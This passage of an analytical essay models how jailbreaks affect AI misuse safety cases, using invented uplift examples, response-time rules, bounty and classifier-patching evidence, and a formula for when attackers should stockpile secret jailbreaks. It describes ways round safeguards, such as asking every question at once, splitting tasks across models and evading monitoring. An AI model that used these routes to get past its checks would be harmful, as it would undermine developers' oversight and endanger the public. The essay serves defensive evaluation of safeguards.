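If an attacker would reach a given chance of success after t hours with the unprotected chatbot, they need t + E hours with the protected one, where E is the time they spend getting past safeguards. Attackers who run out of patience or money before then have a lower chance of success.

The model needs seven inputs.

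| Input | Who estimates it | How uncertain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Threat experts | Very uncertain, because most failed attempts stay hidden |
| Hours that attackers will spend | Threat experts | Very uncertain, for the same reason |
| Chance of success without the chatbot, by hours spent | Threat experts | Very uncertain, because successes are too rare to count |
| Chance of success with the unprotected chatbot, by hours spent | Threat experts, using tests of the chatbot's capabilities | Very uncertain, because tests cover only some of the steps |
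| Dangerous requests per hour of work | Threat experts, using the same tests | Less uncertain, because trials can record what novices ask |
| Hours spent evading safeguards, by number of requests | Testers | Less uncertain, but it depends on who the testers are |
| Harm from a successful attempt | Threat experts | Very uncertain, especially for epidemics |

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated a baseline chance of 0.15% a year that an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. His range for deaths from such an epidemic was 100,000 to 10 million. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, his central estimate rose to about 1% a year. Eleven reviewers gave broadly similar medians, but they had read his report first,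 so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

Experiments on how much AI helps novices have also given very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices using language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

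Both results could be right. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that a biological attack succeeds only if every stage does, so help with information may make little difference while the stages that need materials or manual skill remain very difficult. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, and today's models could help more.

### A worked example

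All of these numbers are invented:

- Attempts: ten novices a year each spend 500 hours on an attempt, at 40 hours a week.
- Success without the chatbot: 500 hours of work give a 0.01% chance.
- Success with the unprotected chatbot: 500 hours give a 0.1% chance. Both chances rise in proportion to the hours worked.
- Requests: an attacker makes one dangerous request for every five hours of other work.
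- Evasion: finding a jailbreak takes 60 hours, and it answers three requests before the developer blocks it, so the average is 20 hours per request.
- Harm: a successful attempt kills 10,000 people on average.
- Limit: the developer accepts an uplift of at most 40 expected deaths a year.

With the safeguards working, each request takes 25 hours instead of five. In 500 hours, an attacker gets as far as someone with the unprotected chatbot would in 100, and the chance of success is 0.02%. Ten such attempts a year cause 10 × 0.0002 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths. Without the chatbot there would have been 10, so the uplift is 10 expected deaths a year.

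Suppose that on release day someone publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can use in three minutes. This changes only the evasion input, from 20 hours per request to 0.05 hours.

| Situation | Hours per request | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | None made | 0.01% | 10 | None |
| Unprotected chatbot | 5 | 0.1% | 100 | 90 |
| Safeguards working | 25 | 0.02% | 20 | 10 |
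| Public jailbreak | 5.05 | 0.099% | 99 | 89 |

The safeguards had removed eight-ninths of the uplift, and the jailbreak restores nearly all of it. If the jailbreak keeps working, the uplift will be more than twice the limit.

It takes time to get that high. An attempt lasts 12.5 weeks, so someone who finishes a week after the jailbreak appears has had only one week of easy answers. Each week that the jailbreak stays open adds about 6.3 expected deaths a year to the eventual peak, which is the difference between 89 and 10 divided by 12.5. If the developer closes it after w weeks and restores the old level of effort, the uplift peaks at

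10 + 6.3w.

The developer has about 33 days to close it before the peak exceeds the limit. The peak is about 37, just under the limit, if the developer closes it after a month, and 65 if that takes two months.

Clymer and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their own example numbers, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. The risk took three months to reach the limit, so they judged a one-month response fast enough. Both results depend on attempts taking weeks or months. They also assume that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. If the news doubled the number of attempts in the worked example, the long-run uplift would be 188 instead of 89.

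### Which premises survive

| Premise of the safety case | After the public jailbreak |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices in the way the case describes | Unaffected |
| The tests do not overstate the effort of evading safeguards | False for the old figure of 20 hours, so the developer must test again |
| The other inputs do not understate the risk | Unaffected, unless the jailbreak attracts more attackers |
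| If all safeguards failed today, the risk would stay below the limit for a month | Still true, with a peak of about 37 |
| The developer will fix the problem within a month | Not yet known |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Depends on the wording |

The last premise appears in two versions. In the paper's summary, the premise is that the safeguards will stay in place "and maintain effectiveness", which a public universal jailbreak immediately disproves. In the full argument, it is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place or improve them, which remains true if the developer responds to the jailbreak. The full version is better because the rest of the case already includes plans for a sudden loss of effectiveness.

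The main claim therefore still holds after release day, but it now depends on a promise about the following month. To justify that promise, the developer had to calculate not only the uplift of 10 but also what would happen if the safeguards failed completely, and it had to leave enough room below the limit.

### Effort per request and time to the first break

If an attacker spends c hours on evasion for each request and makes Q requests per hour of other work, safeguards increase each hour of that work to 1 + cQ hours. The formula does not include the time to the first break. In the worked example, the total is 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5 hours.

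A chatbot that takes longer to jailbreak can still pose more risk, as two hypothetical chatbots illustrate. An attacker gets one dangerous answer from the first after ten minutes, but every later answer takes another 20 hours of evasion. The attacker gets nothing from the second for 100 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak that the developer never blocks. In 500 hours, the attacker gets the equivalent of about 100 hours of unobstructed work from the first chatbot and 400 from the second. The second takes 600 times as long to break, yet it gives the attacker nearly four times the chance of success.

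A narrow jailbreak therefore barely changes the estimate. If it removes the effort from one request in every hundred, the average effort falls from 20 hours to 19.8 and the uplift rises from 10 to about 10.2. Most release-day screenshots show no more than a narrow jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak would matter more if the answer saved an attacker a large part of the work, so the experts who write the requests have to know which steps are hardest.

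The first break matters much more when other people can reuse it. In the worked example, once one person finds and publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone needs only three minutes per request, so the time until publication largely determines when the risk starts to rise. A secret universal jailbreak reduces the effort by the same amount, but only for whoever has it.

When one or two answers are enough to cause the harm, the effort of getting them is the only barrier. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to make for such threats. They leave open what to do about attacks that finish within hours or days, before the developer can respond. A cyberattack carried out by a jailbroken model could be one such attack.

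An attacker could also ask all their questions at once. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. But suppose an attacker in the worked example spends 60 hours finding a jailbreak, then asks every question the project will need before the developer blocks it. The attacker would then have 440 hours for the rest of the work and a 0.088% chance of success. If every attacker did this, the uplift would be 78, even though jailbreaks were as hard to find as before. Real attackers probably couldn't foresee every question, but a developer should test how much an attacker could learn in one sitting.

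### Attackers missing from the model

A model of novices leaves out trained biologists with laboratories and money, who may be few but could do far more damage. The safety case sets them aside by assuming that the chatbot can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices. For recent models, that assumption needs strong evidence. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, where Anthropic concedes that, on a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons, "many models already" give significant help to expert-backed teams. Anthropic added that this reading doesn't match the risks its policy is meant to address.

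There is still a reasonable argument for starting with novices. Righetti estimated that AI coaching would raise the share of people able to make a virus from 20% to 40% among biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and from 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The second group is more than a hundred times larger, so by his figures most of the added risk comes from people with less training, even though each is less likely to try. A developer could build a second uplift model for experts, but it would need better testers and would have to account for attackers who can check the chatbot's answers themselves.

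Unusually persistent novices are easier to include, because the model takes a whole distribution of hours as input. Suppose nine of the ten attackers spend 200 hours each and the tenth spends 3,200. The average is still 500, so the uplift is still 10, but the tenth attacker accounts for 64% of it. The developer would then rely on the part of the curve that its testers are least likely to have reached. If the testers stopped after 200 hours, most of the estimated risk would be based on extrapolation.

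### Invented base rates

A more fundamental objection is that nobody knows the number of attempts or their chance of success, so the final figure is a guess, even though it looks like a measurement. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI involves the kind of uncertainty the economist Frank Knight described, where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. It adds that some relevant events may be ones nobody has imagined. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) raised the more practical problem that unreliable biological data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard to set a credible baseline.

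Asking experts doesn't solve this. Before the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its results. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, while forecasters with good track records but no special knowledge of biology predicted 16%. These groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it gives some reason to doubt a method that takes most of its inputs from experts on the threat.

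After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. That could be sensible, since the trial tested only part of what an attacker must do. It could also mean that their estimates of overall risk never depended much on the evidence.

The best reply is that some conclusions don't need the base rates. In the worked example, the public jailbreak multiplies the uplift by 8.9 whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand, and whether a success kills 100 people or a million. A developer can therefore compare safeguards, or decide which jailbreak to fix first, without knowing either number. But it needs both to show that the uplift is below the limit of 40. With 40 attempts a year instead of ten, the uplift would be at the limit before anyone published a jailbreak.

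A developer that calls its safeguards "sufficient" without giving numbers is still assuming something about how many people will attack them and how hard they will try. Writing the assumption down at least lets others test it. But when some plausible inputs put the uplift above the limit and others put it below, as could easily happen for biology, the developer should say that it hasn't established the main claim.

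### Testers and real attackers

The effort figure comes from people paid to break the safeguards, who may behave differently from real attackers. Clymer and colleagues try to make these testers at least as dangerous as novice attackers. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and replaces those who do much worse than the others. The testers own no shares in the company, because shareholders might want the release to go ahead. They also know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would.

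For a novice working alone, this probably makes the estimate cautious. But a novice could copy a method from someone better at jailbreaking than the testers. Letting testers search for published jailbreaks and buy private ones addresses this well, provided that testing continues after release. It fails if the best method circulates only among people who won't sell it.

Studies of ordinary users can help check developers' estimates of how much effort a break takes. Zhang reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use biology despite the models' safeguards. This would be strong evidence against a developer's estimate of 20 hours per request if its testers had sought the same information. But developers allow a lot of dual-use biology because legitimate researchers need it, so the participants may seldom have asked for anything the safeguards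 were meant to block. A developer could settle this for its own model by giving novices the same requests as its testers.

### Weaker answers after a jailbreak

A jailbreak might get a model to answer but make the answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the fraction of the model's original usefulness that is lost. If the loss were large, the worked example would overstate the danger of the public jailbreak, because the example treats the jailbroken chatbot as being as useful as the unprotected one.

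In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found that more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score on biology and other science tests. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost an average of 7.7%, and only about 2% with the strongest jailbreak. They recommend that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing performance.

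Even a large loss in test score wouldn't bring the worked example within its limit of 40. If the jailbreak's uplift fell in proportion to the test score, Haiku's loss would reduce it from 89 to 60, and Opus's would reduce it to 82. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% in a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, which would still leave 53. Test scores are only a rough guide to an attacker's chance of success. They could overstate it, because one wrong step can ruin a long project, or understate it, because an attacker can ask the same question again.

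The 2025 case handles this reasonably well. Graders score each answer against what the unprotected chatbot would have written, so the developer counts any loss of quality that its testers observe. In the simulation of a sudden failure, the developer assumes no loss of quality.

### Later versions of the method

Since May 2025, other researchers have tried to replace single guesses with ranges. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break each attack into steps and ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each step. They use a modified version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm instead of one number. In the worked example, the developer could report how often the uplift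 exceeded 40. This would stop a single convenient guess from deciding the result, though it wouldn't make the experts better informed.

Murray and colleagues also write that when a safety case attaches probabilities to its claims, confidence in the conclusion requires much greater confidence in each supporting claim. The 2025 case has ten supporting claims with evidence of their own. If the claims were independent and a developer were 95% sure of each, it would be only about 60% sure that all ten were true (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). The claims aren't independent, since the same experts support many of them, so the true figure could be higher. But errors by those experts could also undermine several claims at once.

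In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied a similar formula to cyberattacks, where there is more data. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. They compared this with $1 billion, the threshold at which California's AI safety law treats damage from a single incident as catastrophic, though they acknowledge that an annual total isn't equivalent to damage from one incident. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards and access limits would have to reduce attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access would allow.

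Their conclusion that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion holds across the whole range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime. Whether harm from trusted access stays below $1 billion depends on how well the safeguards work, which they guessed and say a real audit would have to measure. They also assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI, which makes the total too high. For biology, they found too little evidence to estimate the number of attacks or the harm, so they left both blank.

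None of these methods prevents a developer from choosing inputs that favour release. In an exchange on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Clymer worked on the 2025 case, one side worried that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. The other doubted that calling the document a "risk report" would make researchers more willing to write about extreme dangers. The name probably matters less than who chooses the inputs. In the worked example, a developer that wanted to release an unprotected chatbot could lower its estimated uplift from 90 to 36 by assuming four attempts a year instead of ten, and nobody outside the company could easily prove the assumption wrong.

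## Finding and closing a break before it does harm

In the worked example of the uplift model, the safety case survives a public jailbreak only if the developer notices and blocks it within about 33 days. Companies have published useful evidence about how fast they can block a known jailbreak, but much less about how long one can go unnoticed.

### Protection time and response time

The security writer Winn Schwartau introduced a simple rule for such problems in 1999. Under what he calls Time Based Security, a system is secure if

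P > D + R,

where P is the time for which its protection holds up an attacker, D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to react and stop it. In his example, robbers smash the window of a jewellery shop. The glass holds them up for no time at all, the alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers count on two minutes before the police arrive. Since P is zero, the shop is exposed for D + R, or 121 seconds, and its owner should ask how much someone can steal in that time. Schwartau recommends the same pessimism for computer networks, because nobody knows how long their protections would hold.

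People who design security for nuclear sites are stricter about what counts as protection time. Delay is "effective only after detection is accomplished", according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010). A steel door that takes an hour to cut through gives the guards an hour to respond if an alarm sounds at the first cut. If the only alarm is on the far side, the door still delays the burglar by an hour, but the guards don't find out until he is through it.

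The same is true of the hours an attacker spends looking for a jailbreak. If monitoring flags the failed attempts, the developer can use those hours to investigate and ban the account. Otherwise, a break effort of 50 hours postpones the attack by 50 hours and gives the developer no chance to respond. Once the jailbreak works, the attacker needs more time to get all the help the plan requires. For a jailbreak, the rule becomes

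time the attacker still needs the model > response time,

where response time runs from the jailbreak's first use until the developer blocks it or cuts off its user. The clock on the left stops when the attacker has the last necessary answer, which may be long before any harm occurs. A patch after that point is too late for this attacker, though a report to the police might not be.

### A fast task and a slow one

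Suppose a developer takes two days to detect a jailbreak and three more to block it. One attacker wants a jailbroken model to break into a company's network and steal its data, which takes eight hours. Another is a novice who needs the model's advice throughout a 12-week laboratory project. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Network intrusion | Laboratory project |
|---|---|---|
| Time the attacker needs the model | 8 hours | 84 days |
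| Response time | 5 days | 5 days |
| Share of that time before the block | All of it | 6% |
| Attacks completed before the block | Up to 15 in a row | None |

The same five-day response works very well against the laboratory project but comes too late to help the first 15 companies. It does protect the sixteenth, so it still limits the total damage from many small intrusions, but it is not enough if a single intrusion could be catastrophic. To interrupt such an intrusion, the developer would have to respond in under eight hours, which in practice means automatic blocking during the conversation.

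GPT-5.6 has a safeguard of this kind. OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the internal activity of the family's two larger models as they generate text. If the activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the output to the user while another check determines whether to block the answer. The system can therefore detect and respond to an attack within moments, but only if the classifiers flag it, and by definition they missed any jailbreak that succeeds.

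Slower responses have to deal with whatever gets through, so it matters a great deal how long dangerous tasks take. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that they take a long time. Level 3 (ASL-3) protections apply when Anthropic can't rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company expects such people to need dozens of answers over weeks, if not months. Its policy sets the same requirement as Schwartau's rule, but without numbers. Anthropic must find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough that the system doesn't meaningfully add to anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe.

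Anthropic based the assumption on consultations with outside experts. It acknowledges some doubt, because a novice might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone. The company provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis. It believes its safeguards reduce them too, though it is less confident of this.

### How developers find out

Anthropic describes several ways it finds jailbreaks. Besides the classifiers that act during a conversation, it runs more powerful ones over past traffic, where they can take longer and use more computing power. It pays bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for access keys stolen from customers who are exempt from the classifiers.

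The four people who beat an earlier version of the classifiers in a public challenge took an average of 50 hours. At that pace, the top bounty works out to $520 an hour. That is good pay for a hobbyist, but whether it is enough to get people to report jailbreaks instead of selling them depends on what criminals would pay. Anthropic therefore planned to look for jailbreaks on sale and said it might raise its bounties if they were selling for more.

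A bounty brings in jailbreaks from people who want to report them. To find the others, the developer depends mainly on its own monitoring. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers, and monitoring of past traffic has an independent one-in-ten chance of catching each jailbroken exchange. The novice would on average be caught at the tenth exchange, and the chance of finishing unnoticed would be 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. If the jailbreak also evades this monitoring, so that only one exchange in 200 is caught, the chance of finishing unnoticed rises to 74%. A task that takes many exchanges therefore gives the developer many chances to detect the attacker, but these help little if the same jailbreak evades monitoring almost every time.

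OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring had detection rates of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on deliberately difficult examples. The examples were mostly borderline requests, suspicious conversations and synthetic cases, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a jailbreak designed to evade it.

Anthropic planned to measure detection directly by running its monitoring on the bounty programme's traffic, where it knows that people are trying to get past the safeguards, and seeing how many the monitoring caught. This is a good way to estimate D for skilled attackers. The public version of the ASL-3 report gives no result from this exercise, so readers can check Anthropic's claims about reaction far better than its claims about detection.

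After finding a jailbreak, a developer can search old conversations for other people who used it, but only as far back as it has kept them. If it deletes everything after 30 days, the retention period Anthropic set for Fable 5, and discovers a jailbreak 40 days after its first use, it has lost the conversations from the first ten days, which may include those of someone who already has all the answers they need.

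### How fast a known jailbreak can be closed

Anthropic says it can often fix a weakness by adjusting its classifiers, which takes one to ten days. Fixing a more fundamental flaw could require new defences and take weeks or months.

To test the faster method, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier exercise in which people attacked its classifiers, and split them by date. It had language models write variations on the attacks in the earlier half, then trained a new classifier on them. Attacks from the later half succeeded 11% of the time against the old classifier and 0.53% of the time against the new one. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, an attacker who wanted 30 answers would need about 5,700 attempts instead of about 270.

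Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. A company could presumably shorten deployment in an emergency, at the risk of releasing a classifier that blocks too much. The new classifier raised the rate of false alarms on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding harmless training examples could probably fix this, but false alarms from repeated retraining could still add up to a serious nuisance for biologists.

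Some fixes are faster still. In July 2025, CAISI found a way to take over the computer systems that ChatGPT Agent, which acts on the user's behalf, could reach during a session. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the attack worked about half the time and that OpenAI fixed it within one business day. But the attack relied partly on two conventional software flaws, and programmers can correct faulty code with more confidence than they can correct a classifier's errors.

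Anthropic estimated from its evidence on finding and fixing jailbreaks that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". The estimate depends on both how often such jailbreaks appear and how quickly they are closed. For it to hold, a new one can appear at most every 15 to 30 days if closing each takes three days, or every 50 to 100 days if closing each takes ten. A developer that publishes such an estimate can check it against the dates on which jailbreaks appeared and stopped working.

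However, a safeguard that fails one day in ten may prevent much less than nine-tenths of the harm. Suppose the laboratory project needs 12 sessions with the model, and a jailbreak works for one day in every five to ten. A patient attacker can save up questions, ask them on the days the jailbreak works, and continue the project in between. The project would then take roughly two to four months instead of 12 weeks. Since the days without a working jailbreak would slow the attacker very little, the developer would have to rely on catching the attacker during one of the sessions.

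Anthropic also expected jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse, and it tested one jailbreak by having 24 novices, divided into three groups of eight, plan how to obtain a virus. Those who used the jailbreak did no better than those who had only the internet, while those with an unprotected model did significantly better. Anthropic warned against assuming that this holds for every jailbreak. Given what Zhu and colleagues later found about more capable models, a safety case written today shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making answers worse.

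### Patching a technique or a wording

A fix that blocks only the reported prompt gives little protection, since an attacker can rephrase the prompt in minutes. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well fixes work beyond the reported prompts. They gave five kinds of defence one or more successful examples of each of six jailbreaking strategies. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy for the defences to learn from.

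The best defence was a classifier retrained on one example of each attack strategy. It cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies more than 240-fold, and that of attacks using altered versions it hadn't seen more than 15-fold. It refused hardly any more ordinary requests than before. A defence that looked for patterns of text also did well against the original strategies, but lost much more of its effect against the altered ones. The classifier seems to have learned something about the techniques, while the text patterns mostly matched particular wordings.

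Even for the classifier, the difference between a 240-fold and a 15-fold reduction is large. If an attack had worked 60% of the time, a 240-fold reduction would leave it working once in 400 tries, and a 15-fold reduction once in 25. Once in 25 is a serious obstacle for someone who needs dozens of answers, if failures get the account banned, but only a modest delay for someone with unlimited free tries.

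Both experiments probably make the defences look stronger than they are, because nobody in them was attacking the new classifier. Peng and colleagues wrote the altered strategies in advance, and Anthropic's later prompts came from people attacking the old classifier before the new one existed. A real attacker who finds that a method has stopped working will try to find out why. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, so their results cover R but not D.

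Adaptive testers have been harder to stop. OpenAI tried the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on GPT-5.6, using a cyber test that involved hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, about the same share as without a jailbreak. The safeguards initially reduced this to 10.0%, and after further work to zero. But the UK AI Security Institute found other attacks in every round of its own tests and expected to find more.

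The institute's experience with OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 was more encouraging. The two teams met about once a week from May to August. OpenAI dealt with more than a dozen detailed reports, and its fixes included retraining classifiers, changing how it enforced its policies and closing gaps that let content through unmoderated. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger, and a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques. A few months of patches can make the next version of an attack much harder to develop, though a single patch may block only one version.

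OpenAI also keeps its automated search running after release. If it finds a jailbreak before any attacker does, the response time for that jailbreak is effectively zero. But before release, the same search evidently missed jailbreaks that the institute's experts found. It is better suited to catching jailbreaks that other automated searches would find.

### Refusals and bans as friction

OpenAI's safety argument for GPT-5.6 can hold even if some jailbreaks succeed. The company says it is less concerned about one answer getting past one layer of defence, because someone developing a biological weapon would probably need repeated help at many steps. Frequent refusals or bans would create "meaningful friction". For long cyberattacks, it argues that if each exchange needs a separate jailbreak, the model does the task worse and the attacker's cost "increases exponentially".

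The attacker's effort grows exponentially with the number of steps in a task if every failure forces a restart, but not if the attacker can retry the failed step. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each needing its own jailbreak, and each jailbreak works 90% of the time. If the attacker can retry failed steps, the task takes about 56 tries on average. If any failure means starting again, the chance of completing a run is 0.9^50, or 0.5%, and the attacker needs about 194 runs on average. A ban could force a restart, but an attacker who has saved the work can often continue from a new account. In this example, the attacker would need five or six new accounts, one for each failure. The strength of the argument then depends mostly on how difficult it is to open a new account.

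Anthropic's public challenge provides some evidence of friction. It asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Even those who had answered seven needed at least three more hours for the last one. Some of the other 335 may have lost interest, and nobody was banned during the challenge, but one success clearly did not make the rest easy.

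The argument is also stronger if attackers reveal themselves while they are still looking for a jailbreak. According to OpenAI, the institute set off many moderation flags while developing its universal attacks towards the end of the 2025 tests. A criminal doing the same work would probably have been noticed and eventually banned. This meets Sandia's condition, since detection comes first and the remaining effort gives the developer time to act. But OpenAI had switched off bans for the institute, so the tests did not show how many accounts an attacker would have lost or how far the attacker would have got by then.

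Friction fails against a finished universal jailbreak that doesn't set off flags. Each exchange is as easy as the last, and the person using the jailbreak may not be the person who left a trail while developing it. Attackers can also split a task between different companies' models. OpenAI has reported criminals and propagandists using several AI models at different stages of their work, and a developer that sees only ten of a plan's 50 steps is far less likely to recognise the plan.

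### Jailbreaks that nobody announces

All these responses start late if nobody tells the developer about a jailbreak. The public record shows when someone first announced one, but someone else may have found one earlier and said nothing, so the public time to break is only an upper limit on the true time to first break. A model with no publicly known jailbreak for three months may have been broken on the day of its release.

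When Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the press was discussing one jailbreak, but 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI systems, had 11 that worked. It considers 11 a minimum because the suspension cut its testing short. 0DIN also sells tools for testing models and benefits from publicity about jailbreaks, and its count doesn't show how serious the 11 were. Still, the one that Pliny posted is unlikely to have been the only one.

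Pliny made his name by announcing jailbreaks as soon as a model came out, but in July 2026 he decided to withhold a technique. People may keep a technique back to protect the public, to give a developer time to fix it or to save it for a later model, and outsiders can't tell which. The reason greatly affects response time. A developer can fix a weakness that is reported privately before criminals learn of it, but if the finder tells nobody, it stays open until someone else discovers it or monitoring catches it in use.

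In 2025, Anthropic thought secret jailbreaks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. An attacker would have to find a universal jailbreak well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists did, or buy one from a seller who had kept it from anyone likely to report it. A buyer would also risk getting caught. This argument is reasonable for novices, who are unlikely to find a jailbreak that early. It is weaker for a government agency with its own experts, and it depends on hobbyists publishing what they find.

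### When an attacker should wait

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, offers a simple model of how someone with a secret jailbreak decides when to use it. If they wait, the jailbreak may stop working. But next year's AI models will be more capable, so a jailbreak that still works on them will be worth more.

The model has three quantities, all in months. The attacker waits for a delay d. The jailbreak has a half-life h, meaning that its chance of still working halves every h months. The capability of AI models doubles every t months, and each doubling is assumed to add as much value as the jailbreak has today. If using it now is worth 1, the expected value of using it after d months is

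U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. To find the best delay, compare the percentage changes in the two factors. In a short extra wait, the chance of survival falls at a rate of (ln 2)/h per month. The value rises at a rate of (1/t)/(1 + d/t), which simplifies to 1/(t + d). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the value rises faster than the chance of survival falls, so the best moment comes when the rates are equal:

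1/(t + d) = (ln 2)/h, so d = h/ln 2 − t.

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

The essay sets t to 4.3 months, which is the AI evaluator METR's estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI models can complete to double. With a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 12/0.693 − 4.3, or about 13 months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance that it still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
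|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If attackers save their best techniques like this, safeguards are weaker than public jailbreaks and even observed misuse suggest. Some capable groups may not have started looking for jailbreaks, according to the essay, because today's models aren't yet useful enough to them. Under the formula, waiting is worthwhile only if h is greater than t × ln 2, which is about three months here. A developer can therefore remove the reason to save jailbreaks by making most of them stop working sooner than that.

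### How much the model depends on its assumptions

The least secure assumption is that a jailbreak's value rises by the same amount with each doubling of capability, and the essay acknowledges that this could be wrong in either direction. If value doubled along with capability, the expected value would be 2^(d/t − d/h), which keeps growing as long as the half-life exceeds 4.3 months. An attacker with a 12-month half-life would then wait forever, which is absurd. If a jailbreak could never be worth more than twice its present value, the same attacker would wait only 4.3 months. The 13-month figure is therefore an illustration, and the more robust conclusion is that a long half-life and fast progress both make waiting more worthwhile.

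The formula also treats a jailbreak as usable only once, but an attacker could use it quietly now and again next year. Suppose that using it now is worth 1 and saving it for the best moment is worth 1.9. If using it now has a chance q of exposing it, using it both times is worth 1 + (1 − q) × 1.9, which is more than 1.9 whenever q is below about 53%. The attacker should therefore save the jailbreak only if q is higher than that. Good monitoring raises q, so it may prevent misuse today partly by giving attackers a reason to save their jailbreaks for later.

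Nobody has measured the half-life of secret jailbreaks. The essay cites Ablon and Bogart's estimate that a secret software flaw typically survives about five years before someone discovers and discloses it. With that half-life, the formula gives a wait of almost seven years. But developers replace AI models much more often than companies replace the core of their software, so jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long.

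0DIN's counts suggest that jailbreaks stop working much sooner. It had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. All three models came out between early February and early June 2026. If 0DIN tried the same collection on each, the number that worked halved about three and a half times in at most four months, which gives a half-life of roughly five weeks. Even if full testing of Fable 5 had found three times as many working jailbreaks, the half-life would be about two months. By the formula, owners of jailbreaks this short-lived should use them immediately.

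But people had reported these jailbreaks to a bounty programme, and a secret one should last longer because nobody has told the developer what to fix. Fable 5 also came with stronger classifiers, so part of the fall may be due to one large improvement that won't recur every few months. Other developers do less to block old attacks, as the public jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed. Saving jailbreaks for later is probably a poor strategy against the best-defended models, unless the jailbreaks are very well hidden, and a good one against models whose developers rarely look for them.

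Finally, many criminals want money now and may be in prison in 13 months. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as governments stockpile software flaws. That seems plausible, but no public evidence confirms it, though a successful stockpile wouldn't leave any.

### Jailbreaks in actual misuse

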